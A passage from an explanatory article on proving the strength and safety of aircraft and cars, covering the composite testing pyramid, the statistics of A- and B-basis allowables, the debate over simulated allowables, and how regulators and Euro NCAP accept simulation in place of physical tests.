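| Full-scale article | The complete wing or airframe | Usually 2 | Strain and bending throughout, and the final failure | Reinforce the structure, perhaps on aircraft already in production |

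When a result disagrees with the prediction, engineers first check how the piece broke. If a joint specimen fails where the machine grips it, the test hasn't measured the joint's strength, so they redesign the test. If the piece broke as intended but at a different load than predicted, the fault lies in the design or the analysis, and they don't move up a level until the result and the prediction agree.

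The method assumes that what engineers learn from a small piece also applies to a large one. This assumption holds well for the strength of the fibres but less well for forces that pull the plies apart, because these often appear only once the parts are joined. For instance, a stringer that ends partway along a skin tends to peel away from it. MIL-HDBK-3F warns that engineers often treat such forces as secondary and model them less accurately. Engineers run the larger tests partly to catch these forces, and a problem at the joint between the 787's wing and body appeared only at full scale.

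The pyramid has a different shape for cheaper products. In CompositesWorld's *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 2*, Dan Adams compares a wing with a composite bicycle frame. A bicycle maker can afford to break many complete frames, so it needs fewer coupons and less analysis. Aircraft makers test many small pieces largely because large structures are too expensive to break in quantity.

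At the top of the pyramid, engineers work with two loads. Limit load is the highest load they expect in service, and ultimate load is 1.5 times that for most aircraft structures. US and European rules require an airliner's structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

Boeing's test of a pre-production 777 horizontal stabiliser shows how much engineers can learn from one large test article. Boeing's engineers first gave the stabiliser dents that an inspector would barely notice, put it through two simulated lifetimes of flying, and loaded it to ultimate load in selected load cases. Then they added clearly visible damage and loaded it to limit load. Next they sawed into the spars and cut through a section of stringer and skin. The stabiliser still carried about 70 per cent of limit load, enough to finish a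 flight. Finally, they repaired it with bolted titanium plates, took it back to ultimate load, and loaded it until it broke.

The pre-production prototype broke above the required load, and the engineers had predicted the skin's failure from tests of panels with five stringers. According to Boeing's account in the handbook, the next programme would need no such pre-production test unless the materials and configuration changed significantly. In this case, tests lower in the pyramid could replace a large prototype, but only for a similar design in a familiar material.

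### A strength designers can rely on

Designers use an allowable, a strength value set below the average of the coupons, because about half the material would be weaker than the average. The allowable takes into account both the variation between pieces and the limited number of tests. The two common standards are the A-basis value, which at least 99 per cent of the material exceeds, and the B-basis value, which at least 90 per cent exceeds, both with 95 per cent confidence.

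The confidence level accounts for chance variation between samples. If engineers repeated the test programme many times with new coupons, they would get a different allowable each time. In 95 per cent of these repeats, the B-basis value would fall at or below the strength that 90 per cent of the material really exceeds.

*Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems* (Tomblin, Ng and Raju, 2001) quotes the US rule for small aircraft as it then stood. A part needed to meet the 99 per cent standard if its failure alone would destroy the integrity of the component, but only the 90 per cent standard if other parts could safely take over its load.

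The simplest way to get an allowable is to break n coupons and use the strength of the weakest. Let q be the strength that 90 per cent of the material exceeds. Nobody knows q, but each randomly chosen coupon has a 0.9 chance of being stronger. The weakest coupon gives too high a value only if all n coupons are stronger than q, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this must be no more than 5 per cent:

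0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The smallest sample for a B-basis value is therefore 29 coupons. An A-basis value requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 298.1, or 299 coupons. These numbers hold for any distribution of strengths, as long as the coupons are a random sample of the material.

Engineers can manage with fewer coupons if they assume a shape for the distribution. MIL-HDBK-17-1F's *Statistical Methods*, the chapter on statistics in the military handbook, recommends trying the Weibull distribution first, because theory suggests that it suits brittle materials. The normal distribution is easier to work with. The B-basis value is then

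B = x̄ − k·s

where x̄ is the average strength of the coupons, s is their standard deviation, and k depends only on the number of coupons. If engineers knew the true average and standard deviation, k would be 1.282, because 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies above that point. With a finite sample, both estimates may be wrong, so k has to be larger. The handbook's tables give 3.408 for 5 coupons, 1.974 for 18 and 1.527 for 100. For an A-basis value, k is 3.370 for 18 coupons.

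Suppose 18 coupons have an average strength of 1,000 megapascals. The allowable then depends on their scatter, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average:

| Scatter | Standard deviation | B-basis value | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60 MPa | 1,000 − 1.974 × 60 = 882 MPa | 1,000 − 3.370 × 60 = 798 MPa |
| 15% | 150 MPa | 1,000 − 1.974 × 150 = 704 MPa | 1,000 − 3.370 × 150 = 495 MPa |

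The two materials have the same average strength, but a part designed to the B-basis value must be about 25 per cent thicker in the one with more scatter. Testing more coupons reduces this difference. With unlimited data, the B-basis value at 15 per cent scatter would be 808 megapascals, so about a third of the deduction from the average comes from having tested only 18 coupons.

The A-basis values depend heavily on the assumed distribution. A sample of 18 coupons has only about a one in six chance of including even one from the weakest 1 per cent of the material, so the formula has to estimate the strength of that 1 per cent from the spread of the rest.

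B-basis values calculated from very small samples also vary widely. In one example in the handbook, five coupons averaging about 1,600 megapascals give a B-basis value of roughly 1,340. Another five coupons from the same material could plausibly give a value anywhere from 1,240 to 1,520.

### Batches, heat, water and damage

So far, the calculation treats the coupons as independent. In practice, coupons from one batch of material tend to resemble each other, because they share the same fibre, resin and processing. MIL-HDBK-17-1F gives a rule for how much this reduces the information in a sample. If there are J coupons from each batch and the correlation between coupons in the same batch is ρ, then n coupons are worth about as much as

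n / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The handbook suggests assuming ρ = 0.5 when planning tests. Eighteen coupons from three batches of six are then worth only about five. It would be better to test one coupon from each of 18 batches, but a new batch costs far more than a few extra coupons.

For the 777's tail, Boeing used up to 16 batches of material, with fibre from two production lines and three plants that combined it with resin. It tested about 25 stacks of plies. For parts whose failure would destroy a production military aircraft, MIL-HDBK-3F suggests five batches with eight coupons each for every type of test. For a prototype, it suggests one batch with five to eight coupons, so a company can fly a prototype after breaking an eighth to a fifth as many coupons as it would need for production.

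Temperature and moisture make further tests necessary. CompositesWorld's *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 1* explains that heat and moisture together make the resin weaker and less stiff, while cold makes it less ductile. Engineers typically test at room temperature, at about 70°C with coupons saturated with moisture, and at about −60°C with dry ones. They usually break most of the coupons at room temperature and test smaller numbers in the other conditions to work out a correction for each.

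Engineers also test coupons with holes, since bolts run through much of an airframe. Feraboli reports that they never size composite structure using the strength of a laminate without holes. Suppose a hole halves the B-basis value of 882 megapascals from the example above, and hot, wet conditions reduce the remainder by 20 per cent. The designer is left with 353 megapascals, about a third of the average strength of the original coupons.

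A falling tool can separate plies inside a laminate while leaving only a slight dent on the surface. Engineers therefore assume that such damage is already present. The structure has to carry ultimate load with damage an inspector would barely see, and limit load with damage that is clearly visible. Coupons are of limited use here because the worst place for an impact is usually somewhere like the edge of an access hole or the skin directly above a stringer, rather than a flat stretch of skin. Boeing took most of its figures for damaged structure from subcomponent tests.

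### Why failure theories didn't replace coupons

Given the properties of one ply, engineers can calculate quite accurately how much a laminate will stretch, but predicting when it will break is much harder. In the four decades before Feraboli's paper, researchers proposed many theories of failure, but none predicted the start of damage across the full range of loads and structures. Feraboli explains what went wrong at different scales.

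Some theories start with individual fibres and the resin around them. They could in principle describe what physically happens, but they need quantities that are hard to measure, such as the strength of the bond between fibre and resin. They would also have to include wavy fibres and tiny air bubbles, whose positions vary from part to part. The supercomputers of 2009 could not extend such a calculation from a speck of material to a wing.

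Other theories start with a whole ply. Engineers measure the strength of a single ply in each direction and put the results into a formula. A well-known formula, Tsai–Wu, combines all the stresses in the ply into one number that indicates whether it fails. These theories ignore the stresses left in a laminate when it cools after curing, and plies also affect one another in complicated ways. In 2009, engineers certifying large airliners could not use these theories for strength calculations.

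Manufacturers instead measured the strength of complete laminates and limited themselves to designs for which this worked. They placed fibres in only four directions, 45 degrees apart, with enough in each direction that the fibres rather than the resin carried the load. This also reduced the scatter in strength, which Feraboli puts at 6 to 10 per cent when fibres fail and 11 to 18 per cent when resin fails. Engineers could then calculate the strain along each fibre direction and compare it with the measured allowable.

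Even the formulas in regular use depended on coupons. The usual method for holes is a good example. In a wide plate that is equally stiff in every direction, pulling on the plate produces a stress beside the hole of

σ/σ₀ = 1 + ½(R/(R + d))² + (3/2)(R/(R + d))⁴

where σ₀ is the stress far from the hole, R is the hole's radius and d is the distance from its edge. At the edge, d is zero and the stress is three times σ₀, so the plate should lose two thirds of its strength. Real laminates do better, because small cracks near the hole relieve the stress. Engineers allow for this by using the stress a short distance from the edge. For a hole with a radius of 3.2 millimetres and a distance of 1 millimetre, the formula gives about 1.8, and the plate keeps 56 per cent of its strength.

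Even for the same material, that distance changes with the stack of plies and with whether the load is tension or compression, so engineers have to find it by breaking coupons with and without holes. The formula only lets them estimate results between the cases they have tested.

A company can avoid allowables by testing the finished part. Feraboli gives the example of a composite fitting that connects a stiffened skin to the side of an aircraft's body. Proving its strength this way takes 60 complete fittings, while proving it by calculation takes more than 1,000 coupons. For a single part, testing complete fittings may well be the better choice. But if the company changes the fitting's shape, it may have to repeat the whole programme, whereas the coupon data also apply to other parts made in the same way from the same material.

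### Why aircraft makers keep old materials

A set of allowables usually takes several years to develop, according to Feraboli, and the cost makes sense only if a company commits a whole aircraft programme to the material. They apply only to a particular manufacturing process. If a supplier changes the resin or the factory changes how it cures parts, engineers may have to repeat tests at several levels of the pyramid. Aircraft makers therefore have a strong reason to reuse a material, even when a better one is available.

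Companies have since reduced this burden by sharing data. The National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP), in Wichita, works with the US aviation regulator and industry to test materials and publish the results. A company that uses one of these materials can skip much of the early testing. Tomblin and colleagues describe a smaller set of tests it can then use to show statistically that its own parts match the original data.

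Engineers can also pool data from different test conditions. If hot and cold coupons have about the same scatter relative to their averages, engineers can estimate that scatter from all of them together, so each condition needs fewer coupons. Carl Rousseau, a stress analyst at Lockheed Martin, told CompositesWorld that extensive pooling could cut the number of coupons by up to 75 per cent.

Shared data help most with materials that somebody has already tested. They lower a small company's cost of adopting an established composite, so a new one looks more expensive by comparison.

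### The dispute over virtual allowables

Some software companies want to replace most coupon tests with calculations. Engineers would still break single plies to measure their basic properties. The software would then build virtual coupons from finite elements, simulate how damage spreads through them, and repeat the calculation with slightly different fibres, resins and defects. It would use the spread of the results to calculate an A- or B-basis value. Engineers call a value calculated this way a virtual allowable. They would check a few of the predictions with physical coupons.

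*Accelerating materials insertion* (Gardiner, 2017) sets out a debate between Roger Assaker and Rousseau, who had taken opposite sides at a 2015 conference. Assaker, president of e-Xstream engineering, which sells simulation software, argued for simulation, while Rousseau defended physical tests. Both accepted that some physical testing would always remain, but they disagreed about how much was needed at the coupon level.

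Assaker's case for an entirely new material, as printed in CompositesWorld (2017), began with a very large conventional programme. It had 48 stacks of plies, three batches, two panels per batch, three coupons per panel, 12 types of test and three environmental conditions:

48 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 12 × 3 = 31,104 coupons

Assaker put the cost at $5.7 million and the duration at 600 days. With simulation, engineers would physically test only 12 stacks from a single batch. That would take 2,592 coupons and 50 days, and cost about $476,000.

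Rousseau rejected Assaker's coupon count for a conventional programme. Testing 12 stacks instead of 48 would reduce it to 7,776, and NCAMP's standard programme uses only 1,200. Rousseau considered 1,500 to 3,000 coupons normal for one form of material, costing perhaps $500,000, and called that "cheap insurance".

Assaker and Rousseau largely agreed on the price of a coupon. Assaker's figures work out to about $184 each, and at that price Rousseau's normal programme would cost between $276,000 and $551,000. Assaker's reduced programme is about as large as Rousseau's normal one. The software would therefore let engineers explore many more stacks for the same money, but they would not break far fewer coupons than experienced companies do.

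They also disagreed about variability. Assaker argued that software could calculate it from the fibre and resin manufacturers' data on how much their products vary, and that engineers could add manufacturing defects to the model. Rousseau saw no reason to introduce the uncertainty of a model when a company could measure the variation directly. Rousseau has the better argument, at least for a new material. Assaker's reduced programme uses a single batch, so its physical tests can't show how much batches differ, and the allowable would depend on an assumption about that variation.

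### Money at the top, time at the bottom

Most test pieces are coupons, but they account for a small share of the cost. Rousseau estimated that half the money for certification testing is spent on the full-scale articles (usually one for strength and one for fatigue), about a third on details and subcomponents, and about a sixth on the bottom of the pyramid.

Scott Norwood, also of Lockheed Martin, presented a comparison of several of the company's past programmes, summarised in CompositesWorld's *Aerocomposite material certification*. Coupon tests generally took the longest and cost the least, while airframe tests cost the most but were relatively quick. These figures come from one company and cover mostly military aircraft, and an airliner's fatigue test can run for years.

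Assaker said the software was originally developed more for speed than to save money. Customers had complained about waiting for test results before they could start designing, and the aim was to cut coupon testing to six months or less. Rousseau allowed 18 months for a full programme and thought nine was the minimum, according to CompositesWorld (2017). Soaking coupons in moisture takes two months, however few there are, which is longer than the 50 days in Assaker's table. The table assumes that the time falls in proportion to the number of coupons. Assaker replied that the software could calculate the properties of wet laminates from those of dry ones.

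Rousseau also questioned whether faster coupon tests would get an aircraft finished sooner. In Rousseau's experience, engineers begin with estimated strengths, and the final allowables are ready before the drawings are released because other design work takes longer. If so, cutting a year from coupon testing might save no time on a programme that uses a familiar type of material. Faster testing could matter more when a company is choosing between several new materials and has no good estimates for any of them. Assaker responded by proposing virtual allowables in place of engineers' early estimates, a use that Rousseau's objection about measured variability doesn't rule out.

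The two agreed on several better uses for simulation. CompositesWorld (2017) reports that Rousseau favoured it for parts with damage or manufacturing flaws, which are expensive to reproduce in physical tests, and for complicated failures in larger assemblies. A chart by Lockheed Martin (2015) marks areas of the pyramid where simulating the spread of damage was reducing the amount of testing over time, with a note that much of the work on coupon allowables still requires testing. Both men saw a role for simulation in materials without regular plies, such as moulded plastic with short fibres, where the usual statistical methods break down. Assaker still wanted to begin with coupons, because the industry would first need to see the software work on simple cases.

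### Checking a simulated allowable

*Experimental study of a virtual allowables approach* (Starace, Orlando and colleagues, 2021) examined the method for composite aircraft structures. *Virtual Testing Integration and Material Allowables Generation* (Miot, Barrière and colleagues, 2021) describes software that combines simulations with test data. In *Virtual testing of coupons to predict material allowables*, the Dutch aerospace centre NLR offers to predict coupon strengths before a test programme and to replace some of the tests, including for laminates with wavy fibres. An earlier study, *Cost Effective Computational Approach for Generation of Polymeric Composite Material Allowables*, calculated A- and B-basis values for four materials from virtual samples instead of physical ones. None of these sources shows that an aircraft maker can safely do without physical coupons for a new material.

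The statistics make such a demonstration difficult. A few coupons are enough to check a simulation's prediction of average strength, but an allowable also depends on the scatter, which takes many more to measure. Suppose engineers break 20 coupons and measure a scatter of 6 per cent. According to the handbook's tables, the true scatter could be between about 4.6 and 8.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the average is 1,000 megapascals, the strength that 99 per cent of the material exceeds could be as high as 893 megapascals or as low as 795. A simulation that predicted either figure would be consistent with the test.

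Running more simulations doesn't solve this problem. Testing 10,000 virtual coupons brings k for a B-basis value down to 1.304, almost its minimum. But those coupons all come from the same assumptions about fibres, resin and defects, so the large sample makes the estimate for the model more precise without reducing the uncertainty about the real material.

Researchers can check the software much more strictly on older composites, for which companies have already broken thousands of coupons from many batches. They could give it only the single-ply data and see whether it predicts the measured allowables. If it did so for many materials, engineers would have good reason to trust it for a new material of the same type. They would have less reason to trust it for a material with a new resin or manufacturing process, because the defects may be different. Virtual allowables could save the most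 time on these less familiar materials.

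## How a simulation is accepted in place of a test

Engineers can use a crude simulation to choose between designs because a later test will usually expose a bad choice. When a simulation replaces the last test before approval, no later test can catch a mistake, so authorities want to know how wrong the result might be. Engineers use the term "uncertainty quantification" for estimating this possible error. Germany has recently begun to accept simulated crashes when approving some cars. Aviation authorities have accepted calculations for some small changes to existing aircraft since the early 2000s, but manufacturers still prove most of a new aircraft by testing it.

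### Errors in numbers, inputs and models

In July 2025, engineers from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German aerospace centre DLR set other researchers an exercise. In it, a manufacturer wants to add an antenna to the roof of an existing airliner, under a streamlined housing almost three metres long. Participants have to calculate the air pressure on the housing, the load this puts on the pins that hold it, and whether the pins are strong enough. In *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues list 21 possible sources of error, each of which is a numerical error, an uncertain input or a fault in the model itself.

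Numerical error arises because a program solves its equations only approximately. Engineers first check the code, for instance by running it on simple problems with known exact answers. Then they repeat the calculation on finer meshes. Suppose the load on one pin comes out as 20.8 kilonewtons, then 20.2 with cells half the size, then 20.05 with cells half the size again. The change has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.15, a factor of four. If that pattern continues, all further refinements together would change the answer by

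0.15/4 + 0.15/16 + 0.15/64 + … = 0.05

so the true solution of the equations is about 20.0 kilonewtons, and the finest mesh is off by 0.25 per cent.

Engineers don't know some inputs exactly, such as the air pressure inside the housing or the stiffness of its joints. They vary these over plausible ranges and rerun the calculation to see how much the load changes.

The equations may also describe the physics wrongly, as when a turbulence model predicts separated flow in the wrong place. Refining the mesh doesn't fix this, because the program then solves the same wrong equations more precisely. Engineers can find this error only by comparing the simulation with measurements, which have errors of their own. Bekemeyer and colleagues focused the exercise on this error and let participants leave out most numerical errors, partly because engineers have established ways to control those.

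### A pin that passes and then fails

Suppose the pin can carry 32.4 kilonewtons. The highest load expected in service is 20 kilonewtons, so the ultimate load is 30. The reserve factor, which is strength divided by required load, is 32.4/30 = 1.08. It has to be at least 1, so the pin passes.

Now suppose the engineers estimate how far each kind of error could shift this result, with 95 per cent confidence. They allow 1 per cent for numerical error, including what is lost in passing pressures from the airflow mesh to the structural one. They allow 4 per cent for uncertain inputs and 8 per cent for the model. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the usual formula for combining them is

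√(1² + 4² + 8²) = 9 per cent

The reserve factor could therefore be anywhere between 0.98 and 1.18. The pin passes on the central value, but the engineers can't show with that confidence that it is strong enough.

A perfect mesh would hardly help, because the total would still be 8.9 per cent without any numerical error. Halving the model error would reduce the total to 5.7 per cent and raise the bottom of the range to 1.02, so a better experiment would help most. The engineers could also make the pin 2 per cent stronger, which for a pin would be much cheaper than a better experiment. Similarly, according to Bekemeyer and colleagues, manufacturers typically calculate the strength of such joints with formulas that reliably underestimate it, instead of simulating them. For a whole wing, the same caution would add a lot of weight.

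Engineers typically rely on safety factors, such as the factor of 1.5 in the ultimate load, to cover rare events and problems nobody has thought of. Using that margin to cover these known errors as well would leave less of it for unknown ones.

It is also unsettled how much confidence an authority should demand. Bekemeyer and colleagues leave this question out of the exercise because it needs further discussion with the authorities. Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor at Stanford, wanted far more than 95 per cent. In a 2022 article for Aerospace America, Button interprets this as at least 99.9999 per cent certainty that the aircraft meets the requirement. At that level, if the errors in the example follow a normal distribution, the pin would need a reserve factor of about 1.28. As with A-basis strength values, that figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

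### Predicting where nobody has measured

The 8 per cent for the model came from comparing simulations with measurements, presumably at conditions that are easy to test. Wind-tunnel data exist for the airliner in the exercise, but without the antenna. Participants may also use measurements of air flowing over a simple bump. Either way, they have to assume that the error they found in one flow also applies to another.

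The exercise includes cruise at Mach 0.85 and a dive at Mach 0.96. Shock waves are stronger in the dive, so a model that is off by 8 per cent in cruise might be off by 20 per cent in the dive. The bottom of the range would then fall from 0.98 to 0.86.

Predictive capability means using a model to make predictions, with an uncertainty range, for conditions under which nobody has validated it. Approval depends on such predictions because a simulation is usually unnecessary if measurements exist for the exact condition. Slotnick and Mavriplis (2021) write that engineers have calibrated airflow simulations in only small parts of an airliner's range of speeds and angles, but certification requires accurate results across the whole range.

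Regulators mainly ask how similar the new case is to old ones. Guidance quoted in *Additional information and links* (2026), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, tells engineers to consider how accurate or conservative the calculation is and to compare the structure with ones already tested. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at the agency, told Button that it decides case by case and wants more tests the further a design moves from familiar ground. This is sensible, but it means that simulation can replace the fewest tests when an aircraft is radically new.

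### Certification by analysis in aviation

Antenna housings suit certification by analysis because the aircraft itself has already passed its tests, so the manufacturer needs to show only that the addition doesn't invalidate those results. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have accepted airflow simulations as evidence that a housing won't cause excessive vibration, including on versions of the Airbus A330 and Boeing 737. The 2025 exercise also simulates the structure, although approved methods exist for that too. Bird strikes and similar hazards usually determine how strong a housing must be. Bekemeyer and colleagues chose this familiar problem for the exercise to practise methods they hope to use on harder ones.

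Two documents from 2021 set out how simulation could replace more flight tests. In *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification*, the AIAA recommends that manufacturers justify their results, allowing for possible errors, with the same confidence that flight tests would give. *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis*, by Mauery and colleagues including Alonso and published by NASA, includes a plan for developing uncertainty quantification, which estimates a prediction's margin of error. A year later, Alonso told Button that for many required manoeuvres the predictions weren't accurate enough and nobody knew their margin of error. He said none of the research on estimating that margin was "ready for prime time".

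Flight tests for a new airliner typically take 12 to 18 months. Rob Gregg, then Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for airliners, expected analysis to eventually replace testing in half of the flight conditions. Simulation could also make the remaining tests safer. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled just after lift-off during a test with one engine at idle, and all four people aboard died. US investigators concluded that a simulation or similar analysis could have shown Gulfstream that the planned take-off speed was unachievable.

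Take-off speeds depend on maximum lift, which airflow programs still predict poorly. Alonso estimated that the standard RANS method gives values for maximum lift that differ by 10 to 15 per cent from those of large-eddy simulation, which is more accurate. Since lift grows with the square of speed, an error of that size shifts the calculated minimum speed by roughly 5 to 8 per cent. A test crew could use such a calculation to identify a doubtful target speed, even if it isn't accurate enough to certify the speed.

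Progress since then has been slow. *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (Schaefer, Brekemeyer and colleagues, 2024) places wider use of the approach between 2040 and 2050. The 2025 paper still describes aircraft certification as "fundamentally built upon physical testing", even for minor changes. Participants in the exercise are due to present their results in January 2027.

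Regulators' written guidance is also unfinished. EASA published a 55-page proposal for structures, *Modelling & Simulation*, in 2020, and Bekemeyer and colleagues still described it as proposed five years later. A draft change to the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* adds advice on using analysis to show that an aircraft is free from excessive vibration. Regulators already accept analysis for this requirement on antenna housings. For helicopters, researchers have written *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023).

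### What European law allows for cars

*Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods* (2020), an annex to the EU's main regulation on vehicle approval, lists 19 subjects for which a manufacturer may submit a calculation. Most of them concern geometry or resistance to a steady force, such as the view in a mirror, the area a wiper sweeps or the strength of a towing device. The main exception is the rollover of a complete bus. Even for the listed subjects, the manufacturer must first compare its model with a physical test.

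One of the subjects is the bar at the back of a lorry that stops a car from sliding underneath. *Integration of Virtual Testing Methods in Commercial Vehicle* (Teixeira and Laso, 2025) compared simulations of such a bar with tests. A welded version moved 12.15 millimetres in the simulation and 12.22 in the test. When a bolted version was tested, two bolts broke. The simulated bolts couldn't break, but the calculated forces on the same two exceeded their breaking limit. Teixeira and Laso work for IDIADA, a vehicle engineering company. They ran the simulations using conditions from the tests, so this wasn't a blind prediction. Once an inspector has validated a method, a manufacturer can simulate the weakest variant in a family of vehicles and get approval for the others as well.

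Frontal car crashes aren't on the list, which probably explains why BMW had to argue that its simulations were equivalent. BMW says its experts "examined and reinterpreted" the legal test procedures to find where another method could apply. In February 2026 it announced that Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, had recognised the simulations after the TÜV SÜD audit. The company calls this hybrid homologation because it combines simulated tests with physical ones. It says it can already replace "a whole series of crash tests", but doesn't say which ones or how many cars this saves.

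*Automotive Simulation Credibility Experience* (Hnilica, 2026) gives more detail about a pilot project that the KBA also accepted. Hnilica, who works for TÜV SÜD, doesn't name the carmaker. It could be BMW, although the pilot used the crash program LS-DYNA and BMW's earlier work used a competing program from Dassault. The pilot simulated a frontal crash into a rigid wall, a test used mainly to check belts and airbags.

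In the scheme Hnilica describes, inspectors first audit the carmaker. Using a method adapted from a NASA standard, they give a score from 0 to 4 to each of 15 factors, including staff training, records of input data and checks on the code. The carmaker then simulates the crash of one representative car, called the parent, and crashes a real one for comparison. If the results agree well enough, it can simulate crashes of related versions, called children, without crashing real ones.

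The carmaker combines the known uncertainties using the same square-root formula as in the pin example and applies the result as a safety margin. If the legal limit for chest compression were 42 millimetres and the margin 10 per cent, the simulated compression in a child vehicle would have to stay below about 38 millimetres. For fuel leaks and electrical safety, the carmaker has to base its case on the parent vehicle's physical test.

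So a new family of cars still needs at least one real crash for each type of test handled this way, and the savings come from simulating the tests of its variants. A company could save several prototypes if it sells the car in several body styles, but might save none if it sells a single version. EU and UN officials are discussing a general rule that would allow simulation across many subjects, but when Hnilica spoke in May 2026 they still had to agree on definitions and on how credible a simulation must be.

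### Euro NCAP's virtual tests

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, isn't an approval authority and can change its rules faster than one. Since January 2026 its ratings have included points for simulated crashes. Its *Crash Protection Side Impact Protocol* (2026) gives 8 of the 35 points for side impact to simulations of far-side crashes, in which another vehicle or a pole hits the passenger's side and throws the driver across the car. Its *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) gives up to 5 of the 40 points for frontal impact to simulations.

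A carmaker has to submit its simulations at least two weeks before physical tests of two of the same cases. These use a sled carrying the seats, belts, airbags and dummies in a stripped body. For far-side crashes, Euro NCAP picks the two cases at random, so the carmaker can't tune its model to them. For frontal crashes the carmaker knows them in advance, and random selection may follow by 2029. The main limits come from Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025):

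| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Energy absorbed by artificial forces that keep simplified elements from distorting | Under 10% of the model's internal energy |
| Mass added to allow longer time steps | Under 5% of the model's mass |
| Similarity of simulated and measured sensor curves, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Gap between simulated and measured injury values | Under 30% of the injury limit |

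If the simulation fails the comparison, the carmaker may correct the test conditions, such as the dummy's position or the sled's acceleration, but not the model of the car.

The injury criterion is quite lenient. Suppose the limit for chest compression is 42 millimetres, the sled test gives 30, and the simulation gave 20. The gap of 10 millimetres is 24 per cent of the limit, so a simulation that underestimated the compression by a third would pass this check. Klug, Ressi and colleagues (2026), in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, explain that the thresholds had to be strict enough to create trust but achievable for carmakers, since repeated physical tests also give different results. In their pilot tests, predictions for the lower legs were so poor that Euro NCAP left the lower legs out of the virtual assessment.

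The sled tests also avoid some of the hardest parts of crash simulation. The body on the sled doesn't crumple, and the carmaker supplies the deceleration as an input, so the comparison hardly tests whether the model can predict tearing metal or breaking welds. Euro NCAP still crashes complete cars to check the structure. It added the simulations to cover more body sizes, speeds and seat positions.

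Euro NCAP also collects simulations that use detailed models of the human body instead of a dummy, and plans to use them for ratings by 2029. Klug and colleagues note that engineers can repeat any simulated dummy test on a sled but can't do the same with a human body model, so its injury predictions will depend much more on the model's predictive capability.

### Why cars have moved faster

The car and aircraft industries both mostly accept simulation for variants of something already tested, and aviation did so first for antenna housings. The difference between them is therefore smaller than BMW's announcement may suggest. But German authorities now accept simulations of a full frontal crash, a central safety test, while aircraft makers still fly the manoeuvres in their corresponding tests.

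Cost is probably a large part of the reason. A carmaker can crash a parent car or run a sled test whenever somebody doubts the simulation, and can build up a record of correct and incorrect predictions across many car models. An aircraft maker seldom breaks more than one complete airframe per programme, so it has far fewer chances to measure the error in its full-scale predictions.

Crash rules also prescribe a few exact speeds and barriers. A carmaker can validate its simulation at the speed in the rule and then change only the car's design. An aircraft has to be safe at every permitted combination of speed, height, weight and angle, including near stall, so its maker has to extrapolate much further from the measurements.

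The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a simulation slightly underestimates how much a crash compresses a dummy's chest, the car protects its occupants a little worse than predicted in a severe crash. If an airliner's simulated take-off speed is too low, the aircraft may crash in normal service with hundreds of people aboard.

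## Tests that still need hardware and time

Some physical tests remain because authorities are cautious. Engineers keep others because they can't calculate the physics well enough, because damage takes a long time to build up, or because the result depends on how people react. These reasons often overlap.

| Why the test remains | Examples | One such test, and how long it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly modelled physics | Icing, unstable combustion, corrosion | A jet engine idles in freezing droplets: at least 30 minutes |
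| Slow damage | Fatigue, wear, battery ageing | A rig puts a Boeing 787 airframe through simulated flights: five years |
| People | Ejection seats, handling | A seat fires a dummy out of a cockpit on a rocket sled: seconds |
| Legal requirement | Blade failure, bird strike | An engine loses a fan blade at full speed: 15 seconds |

Only tests for slow damage take years to run on the hardware. The other tests need a real engine, seat or pilot, and often months of preparation, but each run is short.

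### Ice, pilots and broken blades

Water drops in a cloud can stay liquid below freezing until they hit something. When they freeze on an engine's inlet or fan blades, the ice changes the airflow, which changes where the next drops land. Lumps of ice then break off and go through the engine, and it is hard to predict when. Unstable combustion is a similar loop, in which pressure waves disturb the flame and the flame's uneven heat strengthens the waves. Corrosion can start from even a scratch in the paint.

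The FAA's *14 CFR Part 33*, the US rules for aircraft engines, has separate sections on icing, birds, ice, rain and hail. In the ground icing test, the engine idles for at least half an hour in air full of freezing droplets, then accelerates to take-off power. Some manufacturers run this test outdoors in northern Canada, so an engine that fails in spring may have to wait until the next winter for a retest.

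A computer can replace the aircraft even in tests that need people. Boeing's *Shaking it up* (2026) describes vibration tests for certifying the 777-9, the new version of its large twin-engined airliner. Boeing and FAA pilots flew scenarios in a full-flight simulator, and Boeing also used a shaker table in a Seattle laboratory. The evaluations took years to plan.

US law requires a blade-off test, in which engineers run a complete engine at its highest permitted speed and break off the most critical fan or compressor blade near its root, usually with a small explosive charge. The engine must contain the damage for at least 15 seconds without catching fire or breaking its mountings. The FAA rule also requires a test with a turbine blade, but the manufacturer may substitute an analysis for whichever of the two tests unbalances the engine less.

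According to *Use of Structural Dynamic Analysis with 33.94 Compliance Policy* (Turnberg, 2012), the FAA accepts analysis in place of a test only for derivatives of an engine that has already passed the test. This resembles the use of parent and child vehicles in German crash approval. The manufacturer must also have validated its model by predicting a test's results before running the test.

Changing the law might not remove many of these tests. The equivalent European rule already lets manufacturers rely on similarity to other engines or "other acceptable means" instead of a test. But Turnberg lists several things that were hard to model in 2012, including how quickly the damaged engine slows down, how the blade and casing break up, and when the parts designed to snap under overload will snap.

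### Five years of simulated flights

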